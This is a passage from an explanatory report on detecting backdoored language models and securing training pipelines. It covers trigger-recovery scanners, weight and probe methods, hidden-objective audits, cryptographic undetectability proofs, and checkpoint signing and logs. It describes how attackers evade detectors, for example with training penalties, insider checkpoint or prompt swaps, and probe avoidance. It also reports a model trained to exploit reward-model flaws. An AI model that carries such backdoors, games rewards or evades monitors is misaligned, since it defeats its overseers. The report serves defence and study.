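3. It puts short pieces of these fragments in front of ordinary questions and scores how the model reacts.
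4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers drastically.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum,

L(x) = γL_attn(x) + δL_ent(x) + ζL_div(x)

where x is a candidate trigger and γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each term. L_attn measures how much attention the model pays to x while it processes the question. L_ent measures how unpredictable its answer is, and L_div how likely it still is to give its usual answer. All three tend to be low for a real trigger, because the model largely ignores the question and moves to the payload.

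The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence). Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger, a harder task because the payload varies. The scanner found working triggers for five of them. One of these triggers looked nothing like the original but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

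Detection is easier because a scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. An attacker could remove this advantage by training the model to ignore near misses. The scanner is also designed mainly for fixed triggers, and according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), it may miss triggers that a developer added as a fingerprint to identify a model.

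A trigger that is a topic or a tone may never leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested this on the model that responds to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. The researchers had it write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that wouldn't have activated the behaviour. The procedure was simpler than the full scanner, but the result suggests that memorisation gives little help when the trigger has no fixed wording.

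### Searching when the payload is known

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assumed a defender who has the weights and knows what behaviour to worry about, such as compliance with harmful requests, but has no training data or clean reference model. The researchers built about 800 backdoored models from six base models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The triggers include single words, phrases, topics and writing styles.

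The first method tried was gradient search, which starts with a few arbitrary tokens at the end of a prompt and calculates which replacements would most increase the chance of the unwanted behaviour. It makes the best replacement and repeats the process up to 300 times. None of the three versions tested ever recovered a planted trigger. They found general-purpose jailbreaks instead, because the search selects any tokens that make the model comply, whether or not they match the attacker's trigger.

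A much simpler method, token look-up, did better. The researchers added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, tried every candidate on about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and was in the top three in 17.

The researchers had put the trigger on the list, so this experiment tested whether a defender could recognise the trigger among other candidates, not whether a defender could find it. In a model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a random list of 24,000 would contain any particular token only 16% of the time. A defender could test the whole vocabulary, which would take 22.5 million runs at 150 prompts per token. But there are 22.5 billion pairs of tokens, and testing them all would take about 3.4 trillion runs. Look-up is therefore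 practical for single-token triggers, but longer ones require a way to narrow the list, such as the leaked text that Bullwinkel and colleagues use.

Some of Hughes and colleagues' results don't fit their claim that look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. In one Qwen model, trained to label harmful requests as safe, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens also produced the wrong label. In another Qwen model, the trigger for harmful answers ranked only 345th. Look-up also fails when the backdoor is activated by discussion of a particular person, unless the defender already suspects that person.

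To separate triggers from ordinary jailbreaks, the researchers measured how strongly a small change in the input would affect the model's refusal mechanism. They call this quantity σ₁. For a candidate c, they calculated

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

A planted trigger seems to bypass the refusal mechanism, which makes ρ small. Removing candidates with a high ρ eliminated most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The cut-off is 0.70 in the method section but 0.80 in the results, so the filter still needs to be tested with a threshold fixed in advance.

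Poisoning also moved the models' scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthful answers, by up to 10 percentage points, while scores on other benchmarks hardly changed. But the researchers measured this against a matched clean model, which they assume the defender doesn't have. Some poisoned models were easy to jailbreak in general, which Hughes and colleagues regard as a warning sign in itself. This weakness is a reason not to deploy a model, but many clean models have it too. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which describes a similar benchmark, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

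### Reading the trigger from the weights

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar recovers triggers without running the suspect model. The method requires the suspect's base model and about six clean fine-tuned versions of that base, which can come from unrelated tasks.

Let ΔW be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a clean reference model. Let x_k be the internal representation of token k when it reaches that matrix, measured on the base model. The method calculates

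σ(k) = ‖ΔW x_k‖

which is large if fine-tuning changed how the model reacts to token k. Ranking tokens by σ alone is nearly useless, because any fine-tuning changes the reaction to some tokens more than others. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own average μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) among clean models:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

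For each token (a word or part of a word), the method takes the highest z across the early layers, then reports the token with the highest value. In one model, part of the trigger ranked first out of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar fixed the whole procedure in writing before running the main tests. The procedure then identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two types of small model. This is impressive for a method that is given no hint that a backdoor exists. However, no model had more than about half a billion weights, and all learned the same artificial question-answering task.

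The study also tested attackers who knew about the method. The method still worked on 12 of 14 models when the attacker left the earliest layers unchanged, but it failed on all 16 when the attacker planted the backdoor in deeper layers and disguised the unchanged layers. The most effective attacker added a training penalty that kept σ small for the trigger. Recovery then fell from 2 of 2 to 0 of 2 at each of four penalty strengths, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy was unchanged.

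Two backdoors are a very small sample. In all eight penalised models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places Khilar examined in the weights, although another token scored highest overall. A defender could report the top candidate from every place instead of only the highest scorer, but that would produce more false leads, and Khilar hasn't measured how many. The attacker could also change the penalty in response. The 14 of 14 result therefore applies to attackers who don't know how the defender will look, but an insider might know this.

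### Probing internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied this idea in 2024 to the sleeper agents that Hubinger's team had built. They took pairs of short texts that differed in one respect, such as whether the model answered yes or no when asked if it was doing something dangerous. The average difference in activity gives a direction,

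d = mean(h_yes − h_no)

where h is the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at one layer. For a new prompt, the probe calculates d·h and raises an alarm if the result is above a threshold. The pairs contained no information about the trigger.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that these probes had an AUC above 0.99 at detecting when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. However, a probe can recognise triggered behaviour only when the trigger is in the prompt, so an auditor who never enters the trigger would see nothing unusual. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use, when the attacker supplies the trigger, than to finding a backdoor beforehand.

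The result may depend on how these models learned to misbehave. TrojAI's researchers also found that linear probes could detect backdoors in language models, often best in the early to middle layers, but how well the probes worked varied significantly with how the attacker had trained in the payload. An attacker who knew about a probe might be able to train the model to avoid activating it.

A probe that detects a trigger doesn't necessarily identify what causes the misbehaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but not all of these controlled the language. Switching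 off some other features suppressed the backdoor, and turning some on produced the foreign language without any trigger. The researchers knew the trigger from the start. A defender who didn't know it would have a much harder job, searching thousands of unlabelled features. TrojAI's researchers had similar difficulty isolating backdoor features without labelled examples.

### Auditing without knowing the secret

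In most detection studies, the defender knows something about the attack. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether people could discover a hidden aim without being told what it was. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model learned about these flaws from invented documents, for example that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. It then exploited even flaws that it had read about but had not been trained to exploit.

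Four teams examined the model without knowing about its hidden aim. The three that had the weights and the training data discovered it, using techniques that included interpretability with sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, failed. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. A customer who downloads a published model usually gets the weights but not the data.

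The hidden aim also affected many ordinary answers, so it was easier to notice than a backdoor with a rare trigger or the narrow loyalty that Lamerton and Roger's auditors mostly missed.

People can't examine every model by hand, so newer benchmarks test AI agents as auditors. AuditBench (2026), by Sheshadri and colleagues, contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, all trained not to admit to them. The auditing agent did best with black-box tools, especially those that used other models to generate varied prompts. Some interpretability tools that did well on their own didn't help the agent much, partly because it also had to choose the right tool and interpret the results. These tools may help more as agents improve. The scores apply to behaviours that appear in conversation, and some AuditBench models don't show theirs reliably.

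### Why most alarms would be false

A detector that is right most of the time can still produce mostly false alarms if few models have been tampered with. For example, Zeng and colleagues report that the detector for Lazarus, a method that plants a backdoor by editing a few neurons, flagged 91.4% of edited checkpoints and 9.7% of clean ones without comparing them to a clean reference model.

If π is the share of checkpoints that someone has edited, the probability that an alarm is true is

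P(edited | alarm) = 0.914π / [0.914π + 0.097(1 − π)]

Suppose a platform scans 100,000 checkpoints and one in 1,000 is edited. The detector would catch about 91 of the 100 edited checkpoints, but it would also flag about 9,690 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only about one in 107 flagged checkpoints would be edited.

| Share of checkpoints edited | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 51% |
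| 1 in 100 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.93% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% |

The detector is still somewhat informative. In the one-in-1,000 case, a flagged checkpoint is about nine times as likely to be edited as an average one. If a checkpoint passes, the chance that it is edited falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,500. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, less than a hundredth of its current level.

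A platform could use the detector to decide which checkpoints deserve a slower examination. Running a second detector of the same quality would raise the share of alarms that are correct to about 8% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. They probably wouldn't be, since an unusual but harmless model could easily cause a false alarm in both. Trigger recovery would be a better second step, because finding a working trigger confirms that something is wrong. If the search fails, the platform can't be sure that the model is clean. Comparing the checkpoint with its declared base model could also help. Zeng and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas their attack changes a few by a large amount.

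These figures apply only to Lazarus-type edits. The detector could catch a much smaller share of backdoors from poisoned training data, which would make its alarms even less informative.

The problem is just as serious for a probe that monitors prompts. If the trigger appears in one prompt in a million, a probe with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every true one.

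### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable, given certain assumptions from cryptography. One of their proofs covers black-box testing and relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only someone with a secret key can produce. The attacker builds a signature check into a classifier, so that its answer changes only when the input contains a valid signature. A tester without the key can't produce one, however many inputs they try. This works for any classifier if secure digital signatures exist, but the proof doesn't rule out finding the check by studying the network's weights.

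Another proof covers auditors who have the weights and the training data, but only for a simple type of model based on random Fourier features:

h(x) = sign[Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))]

The numbers in gᵢ and bᵢ are random, and training sets only wᵢ. An attacker can train the model honestly but choose the vectors gᵢ so that, for one secret vector s, each gᵢ·s is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, the sum changes sign, which flips the model's decision.

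The vectors look like ordinary random ones to anyone who doesn't know s. Telling the difference would require solving the continuous learning with errors problem, and the proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can do that. Goldwasser and colleagues have a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random units, which assumes that a different problem, sparse principal component analysis, is hard.

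Khilar's paper summarises later proofs that extend undetectability to some image-recognition networks. For one class of deep networks, even an auditor with unlimited computing power couldn't find the backdoor. If a backdoor is undetectable in this sense, its trigger can't be recovered either, since anyone who recovered the trigger could use it to detect the backdoor.

None of these proofs covers a language model trained in the usual way. In Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box constructions, the random features stay fixed, whereas training a language model changes the weights in every layer. The proofs also assume that the attacker constructs at least some of the weights, which is possible for someone who publishes a checkpoint or replaces one inside a company. Someone who poisons training data has less control, because the model has to learn the backdoor from examples. Khilar cites Kaneko's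 argument that if training can teach a model to recognise a trigger, the recognition rule is learnable, so a defender with the weights should be able to reconstruct it. By the same argument, poisoning couldn't plant a rule as hard to learn as a signature check.

If Kaneko is right, backdoors from poisoned data are always detectable in principle, although the reconstruction might be far too slow for a large model. No one yet knows whether an attacker who writes the weights directly could give a practical language model a backdoor that no efficient white-box audit would find.

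## Protecting data, checkpoints and records during training

Since no audit of a finished model can rule out a backdoor, a developer also needs evidence of how it made the model. It needs to know which data and code produced each checkpoint, who changed them, and whether the released weights are the ones its staff tested. For each stage of training, a useful record would contain

r = (data, code, settings, starting checkpoint, finished checkpoint, approvers)

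The finished checkpoint in one record is the starting checkpoint in the next, so the records form a chain from the first dataset to the released model. An attacker can use any gap in the chain to make changes undetected. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating datasets and models, therefore calls for integrity checks at every step.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the source address and collection time of web text. For text written by a model, developers should record which model wrote it, because hidden traits pass most easily between models that share a base model. Developers should also log every filter and transformation they apply.

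These records don't stop an outsider from poisoning the web, since the address and date recorded for a poisoned comment would still be accurate. But if someone later reveals that a site was poisoned, the developer can look up which checkpoints were trained on it instead of suspecting all of them.

### Hashes and signatures

A checkpoint can have a cryptographic hash just as an image in a dataset can. The hash is often only 256 bits long, but nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. To sign a checkpoint W with hash H(W), a company computes

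s = Sign(secret key, H(W))

Anyone with the matching public key can check that s belongs to W. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed this exact file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the file was clean when it was signed, because the company may have signed a model that had already learned a backdoor from poisoned data.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) explains that ordinary software signing isn't enough for models because they are very large, developers keep fine-tuning them, and each version depends on particular datasets and base models. Size is the easiest of these problems to solve. A model with a trillion two-byte weights fills two terabytes. Hashing it at one gigabyte per second would take about 33 minutes, and processors working in parallel could do it much faster.

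A recorded hash protects a file only if software compares the two. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes Plugin4Shell, a flaw that researchers at AIR Security disclosed in September 2026. Four major coding agents used hashes to tie each plug-in to a reviewed version, but never checked that the fetched files matched. An attacker could use this to run code on a user's computer without the user clicking on anything. A company that recorded its checkpoints' hashes but never compared them with the files would be just as exposed.

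### A checkpoint swapped after testing

Suppose evaluators test checkpoint A and approve it for release. An engineer with write access to the company's storage then replaces it with B, a copy of A with a backdoor. B has the same file name and size, and almost the same benchmark scores.

If a company doesn't sign its checkpoints, its deployment software could load a backdoored checkpoint that has the same filename as the one the company tested. Customers would then be using a model that the test results don't cover. If the backdoor were discovered months later, investigators would struggle to tell whether it came from poisoned data, an employee or an intruder.

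If the company does sign them, the evaluators compute H(A) before they begin and sign a statement linking that hash to their results. On Wednesday, the server hashes the file it is about to load and does not run it, because the result differs from H(A). The company can restore A from a backup. It also knows that someone changed the file between Monday and Wednesday, so it has only two days of access records to search.

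The engineer could try other approaches, and signing stops only some of them.

| What the attacker does | Result with signing | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces A after the tests | The server rejects B | – |
| Replaces A before the tests | Evaluators test B and may approve it | A hash recorded when training ends |
| Steals the signing key and signs B | The server accepts B | A second signature from another team |
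| Disables the server's hash check | The server accepts B | Separate control of the server's software |
| Changes the weights after the server loads A | The check at loading misses it | Repeated checks of the running model |
| Replaces the system prompt | The weights still match | A signed prompt |
| Poisons the training data | A itself has the backdoor | Data controls and model audits |

Banerjee and Aarne recommend repeated checks, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. They also raise the possibility of a prompt swap, in which the new system prompt contains the password for a backdoor already in the model.

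### Logs that reveal changes

A company can use hashes to protect its records as well as its models. If rᵢ is the latest record and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the log so far, the next hash is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Altering an old record changes every later hash. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the company should regularly give the latest hash to an outsider, who can then tell if earlier records have changed.

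*Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) suggests putting the hashes of training datasets in an append-only log before training starts. An employee who trained on poisoned data couldn't later claim to have used a clean dataset, because the clean dataset's hash wouldn't be in the log. But the log preserves whatever people enter, including false descriptions of a dataset's origin.

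### Approval by more than one person

Banerjee and Aarne want more than one person to approve any change to a dataset or its filters, and any release of a new model. This stops an employee who acts alone, or an intruder with one stolen account. It can fail if two people conspire, which is much easier when the person proposing a change can choose the approver. Suppose 100 employees can approve changes and two of them work for an attacker. If they can choose their approver, they can approve each other's changes every time. If the system picks one of the other 99 at random, the accomplice gets the request only about 1% of the time.

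An honest approver can also miss the attack, because someone reviewing a file of number sequences cannot see that they carry a hidden preference.

Separation of duties means no one person controls a whole process. For example, the engineer who trains a model shouldn't hold the key that authorises its release. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing work on data filters between teams, so that no ordinary insider understands all of them. They acknowledge that this makes staff less productive, could make the filters worse and gives more power to the few people who know the whole system. A company can check whether someone has replaced or weakened a filter by planting examples that the filter should catch. These examples must be kept secret from the people who maintain the filter, because they could otherwise make it catch only those examples.

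Requiring two approvers provides little protection against an executive who manages them both or can override them, and none of Banerjee and Aarne's recommendations deals specifically with executives. A company could give one of the release keys to someone the chief executive can't dismiss, such as an outside auditor, and send the log's hashes to the same person. An executive could still deceive or recruit that person, but could no longer release a secretly altered model on their own authority.

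### Repeating the training

Hashes work well for finished files, but weights change at every step of training, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne see promise in replicable training, in which an auditor could repeat a run from the same data and code and get exactly the same weights. If the weights differed, the auditor would know that the records were wrong or someone had interfered.

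At present, two honest runs of the same training process usually produce different results. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can affect the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) gives 0, because the computer rounds −10²⁰ + 1 to −10²⁰. Chips that work in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, and the small differences grow over thousands of training steps.

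Storage is another obstacle. For the trillion-weight model, saving the weights after each of 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes. Saving them every 100 steps would take two petabytes and divide the run into 1,000 segments that an auditor could repeat separately.

Proof-of-training-data schemes build on this idea. The developer commits in advance to the data, their order, the code and the random numbers used in training, then records a hash of each saved checkpoint. A verifier picks some segments at random, repeats each from its starting checkpoint and compares the results. If an attacker has tampered with m of N segments, the chance that k random checks include at least one of them is about

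1 − (1 − m/N)ᵏ

If the verifier repeats ten of 1,000 training segments at random, it has a 65% chance of finding tampering that affects 100 segments, but only a 1% chance if the tampering affects one. To have a 95% chance of finding a single altered segment, the verifier would have to repeat 950. An attacker who edits a few neurons directly needs to interfere only once, so random checks are a weak defence against such edits.

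Such a scheme can expose secret training data, altered code and direct changes to the weights, but not poisoned examples in the declared data, because an honest rerun of the training would teach the model the same backdoor.

### The copy that people run

The chain can also break after release. Many people run a quantised copy of a model, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. The copy usually comes from a third party, who can sign it, but the signature doesn't show that the copy is faithful to the original.

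The conversion could be checked independently by repeating it and comparing the files. Software developers already check ordinary programs in a similar way, and more than 96% of the packages in one version of the Debian operating system pass. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantised models on Hugging Face. None included all the information needed to rebuild its file exactly, partly because the file format has no place to record how the conversion software was compiled.

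Better records would solve much of this problem. When Liu and Tsai tested four repositories, they couldn't rebuild any of the standard 4-bit files from the published information alone. After supplying two missing settings, they rebuilt seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor and five of eight on another. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on every platform they tested and barely affected the models' quality.

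An exact match rules out tampering during the conversion. If a verifier has to tolerate harmless differences between computers, an attacker could hide changes scattered over about 0.2% of the weights, and a carefully targeted edit could escape the statistical test. Rebuilding also does not protect against a malicious original, since an honest conversion would reproduce whatever the attacker had put there.

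### What Banerjee and Aarne and Microsoft recommend

The controls described so far mostly belong to infrastructure security, the first of Banerjee and Aarne's four approaches. The second is data auditing, which covers provenance and screening for poisoned data, and the third is auditing the model itself. The fourth, AI control, involves monitoring and restricting the model during use to limit harm in case it has been compromised despite the other three. Banerjee and Aarne consider all four underdeveloped and make four recommendations to the US government.

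Banerjee and Aarne first propose exercises in which friendly teams attack AI companies. Intelligence agencies would try to break into the infrastructure, while private firms would try to subvert models on separate test systems, since an attack on a real training run could ruin it. One or two companies would volunteer at first, and by the third year participation could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts. The precedent is a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team, using only publicly available tools, showed that American military networks were poorly defended. But Banerjee and Aarne are uncertain how to test pretraining poisoning, because the poison would have to last through all the later stages of training. The exercises might therefore leave out poisoning, the only route that requires no access to the company.

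They also want NIST to write voluntary standards with three levels of protection:

| Level | Typical attacker | People | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees | About 10 | Up to $1 million |
| 2 | Many foreign intelligence agencies | About 100 | Up to $10 million |
| 3 | The most capable states | About 1,000 | Up to about $1 billion |

This scale works better for hackers than for executives, who need authority more than money to subvert a model. A company could meet the highest level against outsiders and still let its chief executive release an altered model.

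Another proposal is a centre where AI companies and security agencies would share information about attacks. Companies may worry that exchanging details of data poisoning would breach competition law, so the government would have to give them explicit protection. The last proposal is that government research agencies hire three programme managers for work on detecting subversion, securing infrastructure and controlling untrusted models.

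Microsoft's advice is more immediately useful to people who download models. Zeng and colleagues recommend that, before users can download a checkpoint, model-sharing platforms show where it came from and whether anyone has audited it. Buyers should ask which base model the vendor used and what the vendor changed, and shouldn't treat popularity as evidence of safety. They should also give an agent access to passwords and important systems only when it needs them, and require a person's approval before it runs commands, changes files or sends data elsewhere.

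### Legal duties and voluntary guidance

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires high-risk AI systems to be secure against attack. "Where appropriate", this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data or pre-trained components. The article doesn't prescribe particular methods, such as signatures or logs. It also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", a phrase that describes an intruder much better than an executive, but the wording on poisoning isn't limited to third parties.

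These duties will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. In a study of the planned law, the JRC (2023), the European Commission's research service, concluded that safeguards outside a model can often make up for weaknesses in it, but that some high-risk systems using new AI techniques might not be able to comply.

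*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses Article 55, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", and for their physical infrastructure. Article 55 doesn't mention poisoning.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, comes closer to addressing the problem of insiders. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's archive of AI laws). These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification "by internal or external parties".

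This wording covers an engineer who swaps a checkpoint. It probably doesn't cover a change that an executive has authorised, and it hardly fits data poisoning, in which the company's own approved training run changes the weights. The duty to report incidents is narrower. Unauthorised modification of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a company that found a backdoor before anyone was hurt wouldn't have to report it on that ground. A model's deception of its developer's monitors could also count, but only if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

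The California legislature acknowledged that leading AI companies were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks and forbids materially false statements about compliance. If a company's framework says that two people must approve every change to the weights, the company has to follow that rule. But the company decides what to promise, and it can weaken the rule later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

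New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Binding rules mostly leave the choice of methods to the developer. US federal guidance is more specific about data, but it is voluntary. In May 2025, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and allied agencies advised organisations to track where their data comes from, verify it with hashes and sign each revision. NIST's 2024 guidance on secure development of generative AI also recommends confirming the integrity of training data before use.

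### Who pays

Some of these safeguards take far more resources than others. The hashes of 100,000 checkpoints, at 32 bytes each, would take up about three megabytes, and software can compare them automatically. Requiring a second approver takes staff time and delays releases. Repeating a random 5% of a $100 million training run to check it would add about $5 million, and would find a single altered segment only 5% of the time.

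Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives alone will lead companies to invest enough in these protections, and call for research into making them less disruptive. Customers can't see whether a provider checks its weights or lets a single person change them. A careful company therefore pays for precautions without being able to prove their value, while much of the harm from a subverted model would fall on its users. Governments could change this by asking bidders for signed test results, and for proof that the deployed weights are the ones tested, before awarding a contract.
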